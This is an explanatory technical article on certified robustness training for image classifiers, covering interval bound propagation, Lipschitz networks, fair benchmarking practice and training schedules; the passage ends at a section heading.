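# Scaling certified training: how data, model size and training schedule affect deterministic robustness certificates

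## Deterministic certificates and the two ways to train for them

Certified training trains neural-network classifiers so that, for many inputs, a computer can prove that no small change to the input alters the predicted class. It addresses a weakness that came to light in 2013 and 2014, when Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by slightly altering its input, and Christian Szegedy's group independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier get the image wrong.

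The most common defence is adversarial training, which searches for a perturbation of each training image that raises the loss, then trains the network on the perturbed image. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and steps back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Networks trained this way are hard to fool, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no successful perturbation exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts failed to change a network's classification of a handwritten eight, but exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two.

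A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance of the input changes the network's prediction. A deterministic certificate holds with certainty, whereas a certificate from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of the input, holds only with a chosen statistical confidence. Two families of training methods yield deterministic certificates for image classifiers. Interval-bound training computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs near a given image and trains the network so that these bounds guarantee the correct class. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes.

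### Radius, clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Every certificate has a radius, ε, the size of the largest perturbation it covers, and interpreting the radius requires knowing which norm measures that size. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every pixel value to change simultaneously by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

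A certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm cannot be ranked against one in the ℓ2 norm. An image in CIFAR-10, the field's usual set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. Moving each of them by 2/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 0.43, three times the common ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14). But a change within that ℓ2 radius can move a single pixel value by 36/255, which is far outside an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, so neither region contains the other.

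Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both classifies correctly and has been proven robust on within the radius. The definition requires correctness separately because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and the network can be stable on inputs it misclassifies.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the network may be robust on an image even when the proof method is too weak to show it. Certified accuracy can therefore rise either because the network became more robust or because its robustness became easier to prove.

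### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses all the permitted inputs in a box and pushes the box through the network one layer at a time. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sets out the arithmetic. The box starts centred on the image x, with a half-width δ equal to ε for every pixel value. A linear layer with weights W and biases b (a convolution is one kind of linear layer) moves the centre to Wx + b and changes the half-width to |W|δ, where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the lower and upper ends of each interval gives the new interval. The midpoint and half the length of that interval are the centre and half-width for the next layer.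 At the output, IBP gives an upper bound on each wrong class's score minus the true class's score. The input is certified if all these bounds are below zero.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

- first hidden unit: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- second hidden unit: h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.4)
- scores: y₁ = 2h₁ for class 1 and y₂ = h₂ for class 2

Suppose the input (1.0, 0.5) has true class 1 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1. The hidden units' intervals before ReLU are centred at 0.5 and 0.1. Each row of |W| is (1, 1), so both half-widths are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the intervals are [0.3, 0.7] and [−0.1, 0.3]. ReLU leaves the first unchanged and clips the second to [0, 0.3]. The score y₁ is then at least 0.6 and y₂ at most 0.3, so y₂ − y₁ is at most −0.3. The input is certified because this bound is below zero.

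The true maximum of y₂ − y₁ is lower still, −0.5, at the input (0.9, 0.6). The IBP bound is looser because it combines the highest value of h₂ with the lowest value of h₁, and no single input produces both. At a radius of 0.2, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of +0.3, so IBP cannot certify the input, even though the true maximum is −0.1 and the input is robust. Mao and colleagues give a similar example where the true maximum is −0.3 and the IBP bound is 0.6.

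Complete verification can settle such a case by splitting the problem in two at a unit whose interval straddles zero. In the example at radius 0.2, h₂ is the only such unit. If ReLU sets it to zero, y₂ − y₁ equals −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −0.2 over the box. If ReLU passes its value through, y₂ − y₁ equals −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.4, which is at most −0.1. Since y₂ − y₁ is negative in both cases, the proof is complete.

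Here one split was enough. In a real network, each doubtful unit can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete, so researchers set a time limit. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. IBP takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so it is practical to use at every training step.

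### From bounds to a training loss

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which for two classes with true class 1 is ln(1 + exp(y₂ − y₁)). Interval-bound training replaces the score difference y₂ − y₁ with its IBP upper bound. The resulting certified loss is never smaller than the loss at the worst permitted input, so a low certified loss guarantees a low worst-case loss. Gowal and colleagues minimise κ times the clean loss plus (1 − κ) times the certified loss. They start with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lower κ to 1/2 and raise the radius to its target during a phase called the ramp. They also fold the last linear layer into the score difference before bounding it, so that terms common to both scores cancel and the bound tightens.

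Training this way changes the network so that the crude bounds fit it. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) certified an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ℓ∞ 8/255 with two methods. IBP gave a certified accuracy of 26.66%, while CROWN, which takes more computation and is normally much tighter, gave only 17.32%.

The price of this fit is clean accuracy, and the main variants of interval-bound training are attempts to pay less of it.

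**CROWN-IBP**, from the same paper by Zhang and colleagues, uses IBP for the hidden layers and then computes a tighter bound on the output. It works backwards from the scores, replacing each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with straight lines above and below it, until the difference of scores has a bound that is linear in the input. This keeps track of the inputs that the hidden units share. A weight β mixes the tighter bound with the plain IBP bound. In most of their runs, β falls from 1 (only the tighter bound) to 0 (only IBP) during the ramp, because loose bounds do most harm early in training. The backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class, so 10 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for a dataset with 200 classes. Later work by Kaidi Xu's group reduced that computation.

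**SABR** pushes a box smaller than the full perturbation region through the network. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, run a PGD attack, place a box of half-width λε around the point it finds, and shift the box just far enough to lie inside the full region. With λ = 1 this is IBP, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. The true worst case may lie outside the small box, so the SABR loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken the final certificates, because a verifier computes them over the full region after training.

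**MTL-IBP**, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), is simpler still. Its training loss is α times the certified loss plus (1 − α) times the adversarial loss, which is the loss at the point an attack finds. The weight α stays fixed throughout training.

On the hand-sized network at radius 0.1, the losses come out as follows, for an attack that finds the true worst point.

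| Loss | Value of y₂ − y₁ in the loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.90 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial | −0.50 | 0.47 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | −0.45 | 0.49 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 1/4 | −0.50 and −0.30, losses averaged | 0.49 |
| SABR, λ = 1/2 | −0.40 | 0.51 |
| IBP | −0.30 | 0.55 |

The evidence suggests that the best training loss is not the one closest to the true worst case. Training on IBP bounds has usually given better results than training on tighter bounds, apparently because tighter bounds make the optimisation harder. De Palma and colleagues varied α and λ and found that approximating the worst-case loss more closely did not reliably improve the balance of clean and certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP can be tuned between adversarial training and IBP, and the right setting depends on the radius and the verifier.

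Certified accuracy depends a good deal on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the network with De Palma and colleagues' published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255 and certified 50.09% of test images using CROWN alone. De Palma and colleagues had reported 63.24% with complete verification.

### Lipschitz networks

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. In the ℓ2 norm, ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input.

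Every ordinary feed-forward network of such layers is therefore Lipschitz, but the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 2 give a product of 1,024. Designers of Lipschitz networks avoid this by holding every layer to a constant of 1, which keeps the product at 1 at any depth. They can do this by rescaling the weights or by keeping each weight matrix orthogonal, for instance.

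If the input to a 1-Lipschitz network moves by at most ε in ℓ2, the network's vector of scores also moves by at most ε. In the worst case, the top score falls by ε/√2 and the runner-up rises by ε/√2, which shrinks the margin between them by √2·ε. The prediction is therefore certified not to change whenever the original margin exceeds √2·ε. At the common radius of 36/255, the margin has to exceed 0.20. An image whose top two scores are 0.90 and 0.55 has a margin of 0.35, so its certified radius is 0.35/√2, or about 0.25, and it passes. With scores of 0.90 and 0.75, the radius would be about 0.11 and the image would fail.

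A large margin does not show that a prediction is robust unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

The architecture fixes only the Lipschitz constant, so training has to produce the margins. A common loss subtracts an offset, typically √2·ε, from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so the loss is low only when the margin is wide. Certification then takes one forward pass, with no separate verifier or time limit. The certificate is still conservative wherever the network's output changes more slowly than the constant allows.

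It also depends on computing that constant correctly. The power method, a standard way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a published implementation whose flaws led it to report 98.42% of the MNIST test images (handwritten digits) as robust within an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

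Most Lipschitz networks work in ℓ2, but some designs target ℓ∞ directly. In an ℓ∞-distance net, each unit outputs the largest absolute difference between its inputs and a learned vector, plus a bias, instead of a weighted sum of its inputs. SortNet generalises this by taking a weighted sum of the sorted absolute differences. Both are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so a perturbation of size ε can move each score by up to ε. The margin therefore has to exceed 2ε, which is about 0.063 at a radius of 8/255.

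### The standard tests and the question

Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images in 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Papers on interval-bound methods usually report results at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report results at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

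ImageNet has been very hard for interval-bound training. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 1/255, on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Five years later, De Palma and colleagues cited 9.54% as the best previous result in that setting.

Interval-bound papers also use a common network, CNN7, which has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The convolutions have 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, and the first fully connected layer has 512 units. CNN7 has the same layers as the largest network Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each unit's values across a batch of images) added. That network had 17 million parameters, 16.8 million of them in the first fully connected layer, so most of CNN7's parameters are in that layer too.

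Kaulen and colleagues tuned all four interval-bound methods on CNN7, using the same search budget for each. They list two of the resulting networks per method for each test, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
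| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the search chose its settings on the test images, but the pattern is still informative. At the small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP add roughly seven to nine points of certified accuracy over IBP. At 8/255, all four methods are within a point of each other and plain IBP is slightly ahead, so further gains at that radius may have to come from something other than a better loss.

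More training images, a larger network, and a longer or differently arranged training schedule might each raise certified accuracy, and each has some evidence behind it. Prach and Lampert (2024) conclude in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance, but the certified networks they based this on were 1-Lipschitz. Mao and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of interval-bound networks by making them wider, but got no such gain from making them deeper. Kaulen and colleagues used the same images and no larger network, and improved on CROWN-IBP's best published certified accuracy at 2/255 by almost four points. They did this by retuning settings that included the lengths of the warm-up (the initial training on the clean loss alone) and the ramp.

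There is also reason to expect the two families to respond differently, because a Lipschitz network keeps its Lipschitz constant of 1 at any size, whereas each layer added to an interval-bound network can loosen the bounds further. Anyone with limited effort to put into training therefore needs to know whether data, model size or training schedule affects certified accuracy most, and whether the answer is the same for both families.

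## Measuring whether a change raises certified accuracy

Retuning alone can raise certified accuracy by several points. If a team tunes a larger network more carefully than the smaller one it is compared with, tuning may explain the whole gain. Random variation between training runs, the choice of verifier and tuning on test images can also produce false gains. The procedure below guards against these errors, whether the change is more training images, a larger network or a different schedule.

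1. Fix the norm, the radius, the verifier and its time limit, and keep them the same for every network.
2. Retrain the baseline (the network without the change) in the same code, and give it as many tuning trials as the changed network gets.
3. Set aside some training images as a validation set, choose every setting on them, and use the test images once, at the end.
4. Train both networks several times with different random seeds, and report the average and the spread.
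5. Report clean and certified accuracy together, at several trade-offs between them if possible.

### A fair baseline

A published figure makes a poor baseline, partly because two implementations of the same method can give different results. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CNN7 with De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. Without complete verification, they certified 32.33% of the test images, against a published 34.64%. Clean accuracy was a point higher than published, so some of the difference reflects a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Even so, a team using this implementation with the published figure as its baseline would have needed to gain more than two points just to match it.

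Papers on interval-bound training have often copied baseline results from earlier work, even when that work used a different verifier, schedule or amount of tuning. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reran the main methods under common conditions. It compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and two related methods, TAPS and STAPS, which use IBP for the early layers and an attack for the rest. Every method used the same network (CNN7), the same initialisation, the same schedule for a given test, and the same complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *CTBENCH* also tuned each method over a grid of settings, including the training radius and a penalty on large weights.

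CTBENCH also corrects the code to set batch normalisation statistics once per batch. Some earlier implementations computed them on parts of a batch or let them change partway through a training step.

In CTBENCH, certified accuracy rose in most settings, and the lead of the newer methods shrank. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from the published 0.47 points to 0.13. At 2/255 it fell from 10.4 points to 8.4, so the newer loss still makes a large difference there. Mao and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the repairs and the tuning. In a partial check, for IBP on MNIST at ℓ∞ 0.3, the published settings gave a certified accuracy of 93.10% in the old code and 93.18% in the new, and tuning raised it to 93.80%.

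Even CTBENCH left a lot of tuning undone. For SABR, it mostly kept the published size of the small box, which on Tiny ImageNet meant a half-width of 0.4 times the perturbation radius. Kaulen and colleagues later searched a much wider range and found their best settings at 0.002 times the radius or less. SABR's certified accuracy rose from CTBENCH's 20.96% to 28.86%, and MTL-IBP's lead over it fell from 6.8 percentage points to 1.8. Some of the rise may come from the network, since CTBENCH used a version of CNN7 that needs slightly less compute on this dataset. But a badly chosen setting for SABR probably explains most of MTL-IBP's apparent advantage.

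### Pareto fronts

Every interval-bound method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight α in MTL-IBP, so results from a single network cannot represent the whole method. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto front, where moving from one setting to another can raise one accuracy only by lowering the other.

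Kaulen and colleagues found the fronts of the four interval-bound methods by running three searches of 100 trials for each method and test, training one network per trial. Each search began with ten random configurations, then repeatedly fitted a statistical model to the results so far and tried the configuration with the largest predicted improvement to the front. Depending on the method, the search varied 12 to 14 hyperparameters at once, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the training radius and the lengths of the warm-up and ramp. The total number of epochs was fixed at 160 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for Tiny ImageNet, and at 260 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

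The search used fast, incomplete verifiers such as IBP and CROWN because complete verification of every trial would have taken far too much compute. The team then merged the three fronts, dropped near-duplicates, and ran complete verification on the remaining settings.

The table gives the two ends of each front and a setting from the middle. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. MTL-IBP's front on Tiny ImageNet has only two settings.

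| Test | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
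| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |

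SABR's front at 2/255 shows why certified accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy. Moving from the first setting to the middle one lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1 points. A paper that reported only certified accuracy could present that move as progress, although the method, network and data are the same. Moving on to the last setting lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4. To count as an improvement, a larger network or training set has to beat the baseline's whole front, or at least reach higher certified accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

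The fronts also show that earlier comparisons had under-tuned the methods. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost four points of certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy rose from 67.60% in CTBENCH to 76.33%. At 8/255, the search seldom raised certified accuracy, but it often found settings with higher clean accuracy and about the same certified accuracy.

The fronts also show the near-tie between the four methods at that radius, since each method contributes at least one setting to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where clean accuracy is high, while SABR and MTL-IBP do best where certified accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since IBP was introduced.

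A team that can't run 300 trials can trace a rough front by varying one setting. Kaulen and colleagues took De Palma and colleagues' published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and tried 20 values of α with the other settings fixed. Measured with CROWN, the resulting front was about as good as the full search's at 8/255 and somewhat worse in places at 2/255. This shortcut depends on the other settings already being well tuned, which may not be true for a new network size or dataset.

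A shorter search is also possible but carries some risk. Fifty trials per search usually came close to the final front, but the area under SABR's Tiny ImageNet front grew another 9% between trials 50 and 100. The team has released 145 networks from the fronts, as *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, so others can test their verification set-up on networks with known results before they train anything.

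### Tuning on the test images

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their accuracy on the test images. The best score is then partly due to luck, and the effect of luck tends to grow with the number of settings tried. For example, if ten settings are equally good and their measured accuracies scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest measured accuracy will be about 0.6 points too high on average.

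Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test images in their main study so that others could compare results, though they called the practice "clearly problematic". They then measured its effect by repeating the searches on CIFAR-10 with a validation set, a randomly chosen 20% of the training images. The fronts tuned on the test images dominated those tuned on the validation images for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They plot the gap without giving figures for it, and conclude that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance.

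That conclusion is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the experiment cannot establish its size. Holding out 20% of the images left 40,000 for training instead of 50,000, and the paper does not describe retraining on the full set after the search had chosen its settings. The worked example for *CTRAIN*, the RWTH Aachen University software library used in the study, has no such step either. It loads a network saved during the search and tests it directly, though it comes from a later version of the library than the study used. Some of the gap may therefore come from training on a fifth fewer images.

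Retraining on all 50,000 images with the settings chosen on the validation set would remove this confusion. Retraining matters most in a study of how certified accuracy depends on the amount of data, because holding out a validation set reduces that amount. Either both the baseline and the changed network should be retrained, or neither.

Stopping at the epoch with the best test accuracy is a smaller version of the same error. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) compared the best and last epochs of their Lipschitz networks. Certified accuracy always differed by less than 0.5 points, but some of the gains that papers report are no larger.

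### Verification time limits

Verification adds almost no time to an experiment on Lipschitz networks, but complete verification of interval-bound networks can take much longer than training. In CTBENCH, training the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 10 hours on one GPU, and certifying it took about 75 hours.

The verifier spends most of that time on images it never settles. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the CIFAR-10 fronts kept nearly all the same settings. The time needed to verify MTL-IBP's front at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and SABR's from 1,585 to 227. These are six- to sevenfold savings, although the paper reports more than tenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough.

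A shorter time limit for the verifier lowers certified accuracy, so a team can use a short limit to choose between settings but should use a long one for the final networks. It should also reduce the verifier's time before the number of tuning trials, because running fewer trials worsened the fronts more.

Kaulen and colleagues warn that a short time limit, even if it is the same for every network, may favour smaller networks, which are quicker to verify. One safeguard is to count the undecided images, those for which the verifier found no proof and the attack found no counterexample. In CTBENCH at 2/255, attacks failed on 67.69% of test images for the MTL-IBP network and the verifier certified 64.41%, which leaves 3.3% undecided. For the IBP network, 0.1% were undecided. If a larger network's certified accuracy is one point below a smaller network's and 3% of its images are undecided, a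 longer limit could reverse the result.

Dropping complete verification altogether can reverse the ranking of networks. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks with CROWN-IBP bounds and with a complete verifier. Certified accuracy was 54.57% with CROWN-IBP and 55.99% with the complete verifier for the network trained with IBP, and 23.31% and 64.41% for the one trained with MTL-IBP. The IBP network is therefore 31 points ahead under CROWN-IBP but more than eight points behind under complete verification.

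Even within a single method, incomplete verification can rank settings unreliably at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues compared the rankings of the settings on each front under incomplete and complete verification, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical. For MTL-IBP, the correlation was 0.33 at 2/255 and 0.98 at 8/255. The other methods also had higher correlations at 8/255, so incomplete verification is reasonable for screening at that radius. The searches at 2/255 relied on incomplete verification, so they may have missed some good settings.

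The choice of complete verifier matters much less. Mao and colleagues ran two complete verifiers on one network at 2/255, and the two gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 test images.

### Run-to-run noise

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed give different networks, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the images. CTBENCH includes averages over three seeds. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of certified accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.09 to 0.68 points, depending on the method and radius.

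Differences between seeds are large enough to change a ranking. In CTBENCH's main results at 8/255, which come from single runs, STAPS ranks fifth of the six certified methods with 35.11%. Averaged over three seeds, it ranks first with 35.32%. The Pareto fronts also rely on single runs, since each trial in the search trained only one network. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen CIFAR-10 settings at 2/255 with three seeds, some settings on the fronts dominated others, so a few had been included by luck. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as ties.

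There is less evidence on noise in Lipschitz networks. Altstidl and colleagues estimate that changing the random seed, the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training) or the learning-rate schedule can raise certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point. They ran each configuration only once, because a run took one to two days on an A100 graphics card, so this range is a rule of thumb, not a measured standard deviation. It also combines chance variation from the seed with changes to dropout and the learning-rate schedule that may have a real effect.

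Their results show how misleading a single pair of runs can be. They trained a Lipschitz network called LOT, whose layers are orthogonal, at three depths and three training lengths, with two learning-rate schedules, one that lowers the rate in steps and one that lowers it smoothly. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, switching to the smooth schedule changed certified accuracy by between −0.22 and +1.02 points across the nine pairs. One pair alone might have suggested that the smooth schedule was slightly harmful or worth a full point. The average gain was 0.42 points, about three times its standard error, so the benefit is probably real. Repeating a comparison at several model sizes or training lengths can thus partly substitute for repeating it with several seeds.

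A small gain in certified accuracy between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Suppose a team trains CNN7 with IBP on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 2/255 and gets a certified accuracy of 55.3%, then retrains with more images and gets 55.9%. CTBENCH reports a standard deviation of 0.68 points for IBP in this test, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.68 × √2, or 0.96 points. Even if the extra images have no effect, the second run will beat the first by 0.6 points or more about 27% of the time.

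Selective reporting makes this worse. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers typically trained with three seeds and reported the best result. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 0.58 points. If the team reports the best of three runs for the new network but trains the baseline once, it should expect a gain of about 0.6 points even from a change that has no effect. CTBENCH's main result for IBP, 55.99%, is 0.67 points above its own three-seed average of 55.32%, although nothing was changed between them.

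A significance test on the test images can show that two trained networks differ, but not that the change in setting caused the difference. Suppose the new network alone certifies 330 of the images and the old one alone certifies 270. The difference of 60 is 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But two networks trained with the same setting and different seeds can differ just as much.

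More runs make smaller gains detectable. With n runs of each network, the standard error of the difference is 0.68 × √(2/n), so a gain of 0.6 points reaches twice its standard error only with about ten runs of each. With three runs of each, the gain would have to be about 1.1 points. MTL-IBP varied less in the same test, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so three runs of each would be just enough to detect a gain of 0.6 points. These thresholds are approximate because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain.

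## Setting the schedule for interval-bound training

Changing the schedule requires no extra images or larger network, so it is the easiest of the three changes to try. It can also do the most harm, because a network trained with interval bounds on a bad schedule may learn nothing.

### Why training cannot start at the full radius

When Gowal and colleagues trained IBP networks on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 without raising the radius gradually, none got above 11.35% accuracy. A network that labels every image a one gets this score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones.

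In a linear layer, the effects of positive and negative weights on an ordinary signal largely cancel, but the half-width |W|δ has no such cancellation because |W| has no negative entries. Standard initialisations scale the weights to keep the ordinary signal at a steady size from layer to layer, and weights of that size make the intervals grow.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how fast the intervals grow. If each unit in a layer has n inputs, the layer and its ReLU multiply the average interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. Under Xavier initialisation, the default in popular deep-learning libraries, this factor is √n/4. On CIFAR-10, the units in CNN7's six hidden layers have 27, 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152 and 32,768 inputs, which gives factors of about 1.3, 6, 6, 8.5, 8.5 and 45. Their product is about 150,000.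 At a radius of 8/255, each pixel value's interval is 0.063 wide, so the intervals at the last hidden layer would be more than 9,000 wide before training begins. This calculation leaves out batch normalisation, which does not eliminate the growth.

With bounds this loose, the certified loss is enormous, and training can easily reduce it by switching units off. A unit whose upper bound before ReLU is zero or less outputs zero for every permitted input, so its interval has no width. If too many units are switched off, the scores stop depending on the image. A network that gives all ten classes equal scores has a certified loss of ln 10, or 2.30, which is far below the starting value. Units that are switched off also pass back no gradient, so training may never recover.

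When training starts at a radius of zero, the intervals have no width, so the certified loss equals the clean loss. As the radius grows, the network can adjust its weights to keep the intervals narrow while still telling the classes apart.

### The phases of a schedule

A full schedule has four parts:

1. **Warm-up:** train on the clean loss alone, with a radius of zero.
2. **Ramp:** raise the radius from zero to the training radius, and shift weight from the clean loss to the certified loss.
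3. **Full-radius training:** hold the radius and the weights of the two losses constant.
4. **Learning-rate decay:** during full-radius training, cut the learning rate once or twice so that the network settles.

Suppose the warm-up lasts W steps and the ramp R steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Let p be the progress through the ramp at step t: 0 up to step W, (t − W)/R during the ramp, and 1 afterwards. The schedule is then

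- radius: ε(t) = p · ε_train
- weight on the clean loss: κ(t) = κ_start − p · (κ_start − κ_end)
- loss: κ(t) × clean loss + (1 − κ(t)) × certified loss at radius ε(t)

The training radius ε_train can be larger than the test radius. The value of κ has no effect during the warm-up, because the two losses are equal at a radius of zero.

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, for example, Gowal and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 1,600 images, or 3,200 epochs of 31.25 steps each. The warm-up lasted 5,000 steps and the ramp 50,000. They trained at a radius of 8.8/255, 10% above the target. They tried final κ values of 1/2 and 0 and kept whichever gave the better result. The table uses 1/2.

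| Step | Epoch | What happens | Radius | κ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Warm-up starts | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 160 | Ramp starts | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 30,000 | 960 | Ramp is half done | 4.4/255 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 55,000 | 1,760 | Full-radius training starts | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 1,920 | First decay | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 90,000 | 2,880 | Second decay | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
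| 100,000 | 3,200 | Training ends | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

At step 30,000, for instance, p is (30,000 − 5,000)/50,000, or 1/2. The radius is then half of 8.8/255, and the loss gives the clean term a weight of 3/4 and the certified term a weight of 1/4.

More recent schedules usually replace the linear ramp with a smoothed one, in which the radius rises exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that. This keeps the radius small early on, when the bounds are loosest. According to Kaulen and colleagues, smoothed ramps have given better results than linear ones.

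### From 3,200 epochs to 160

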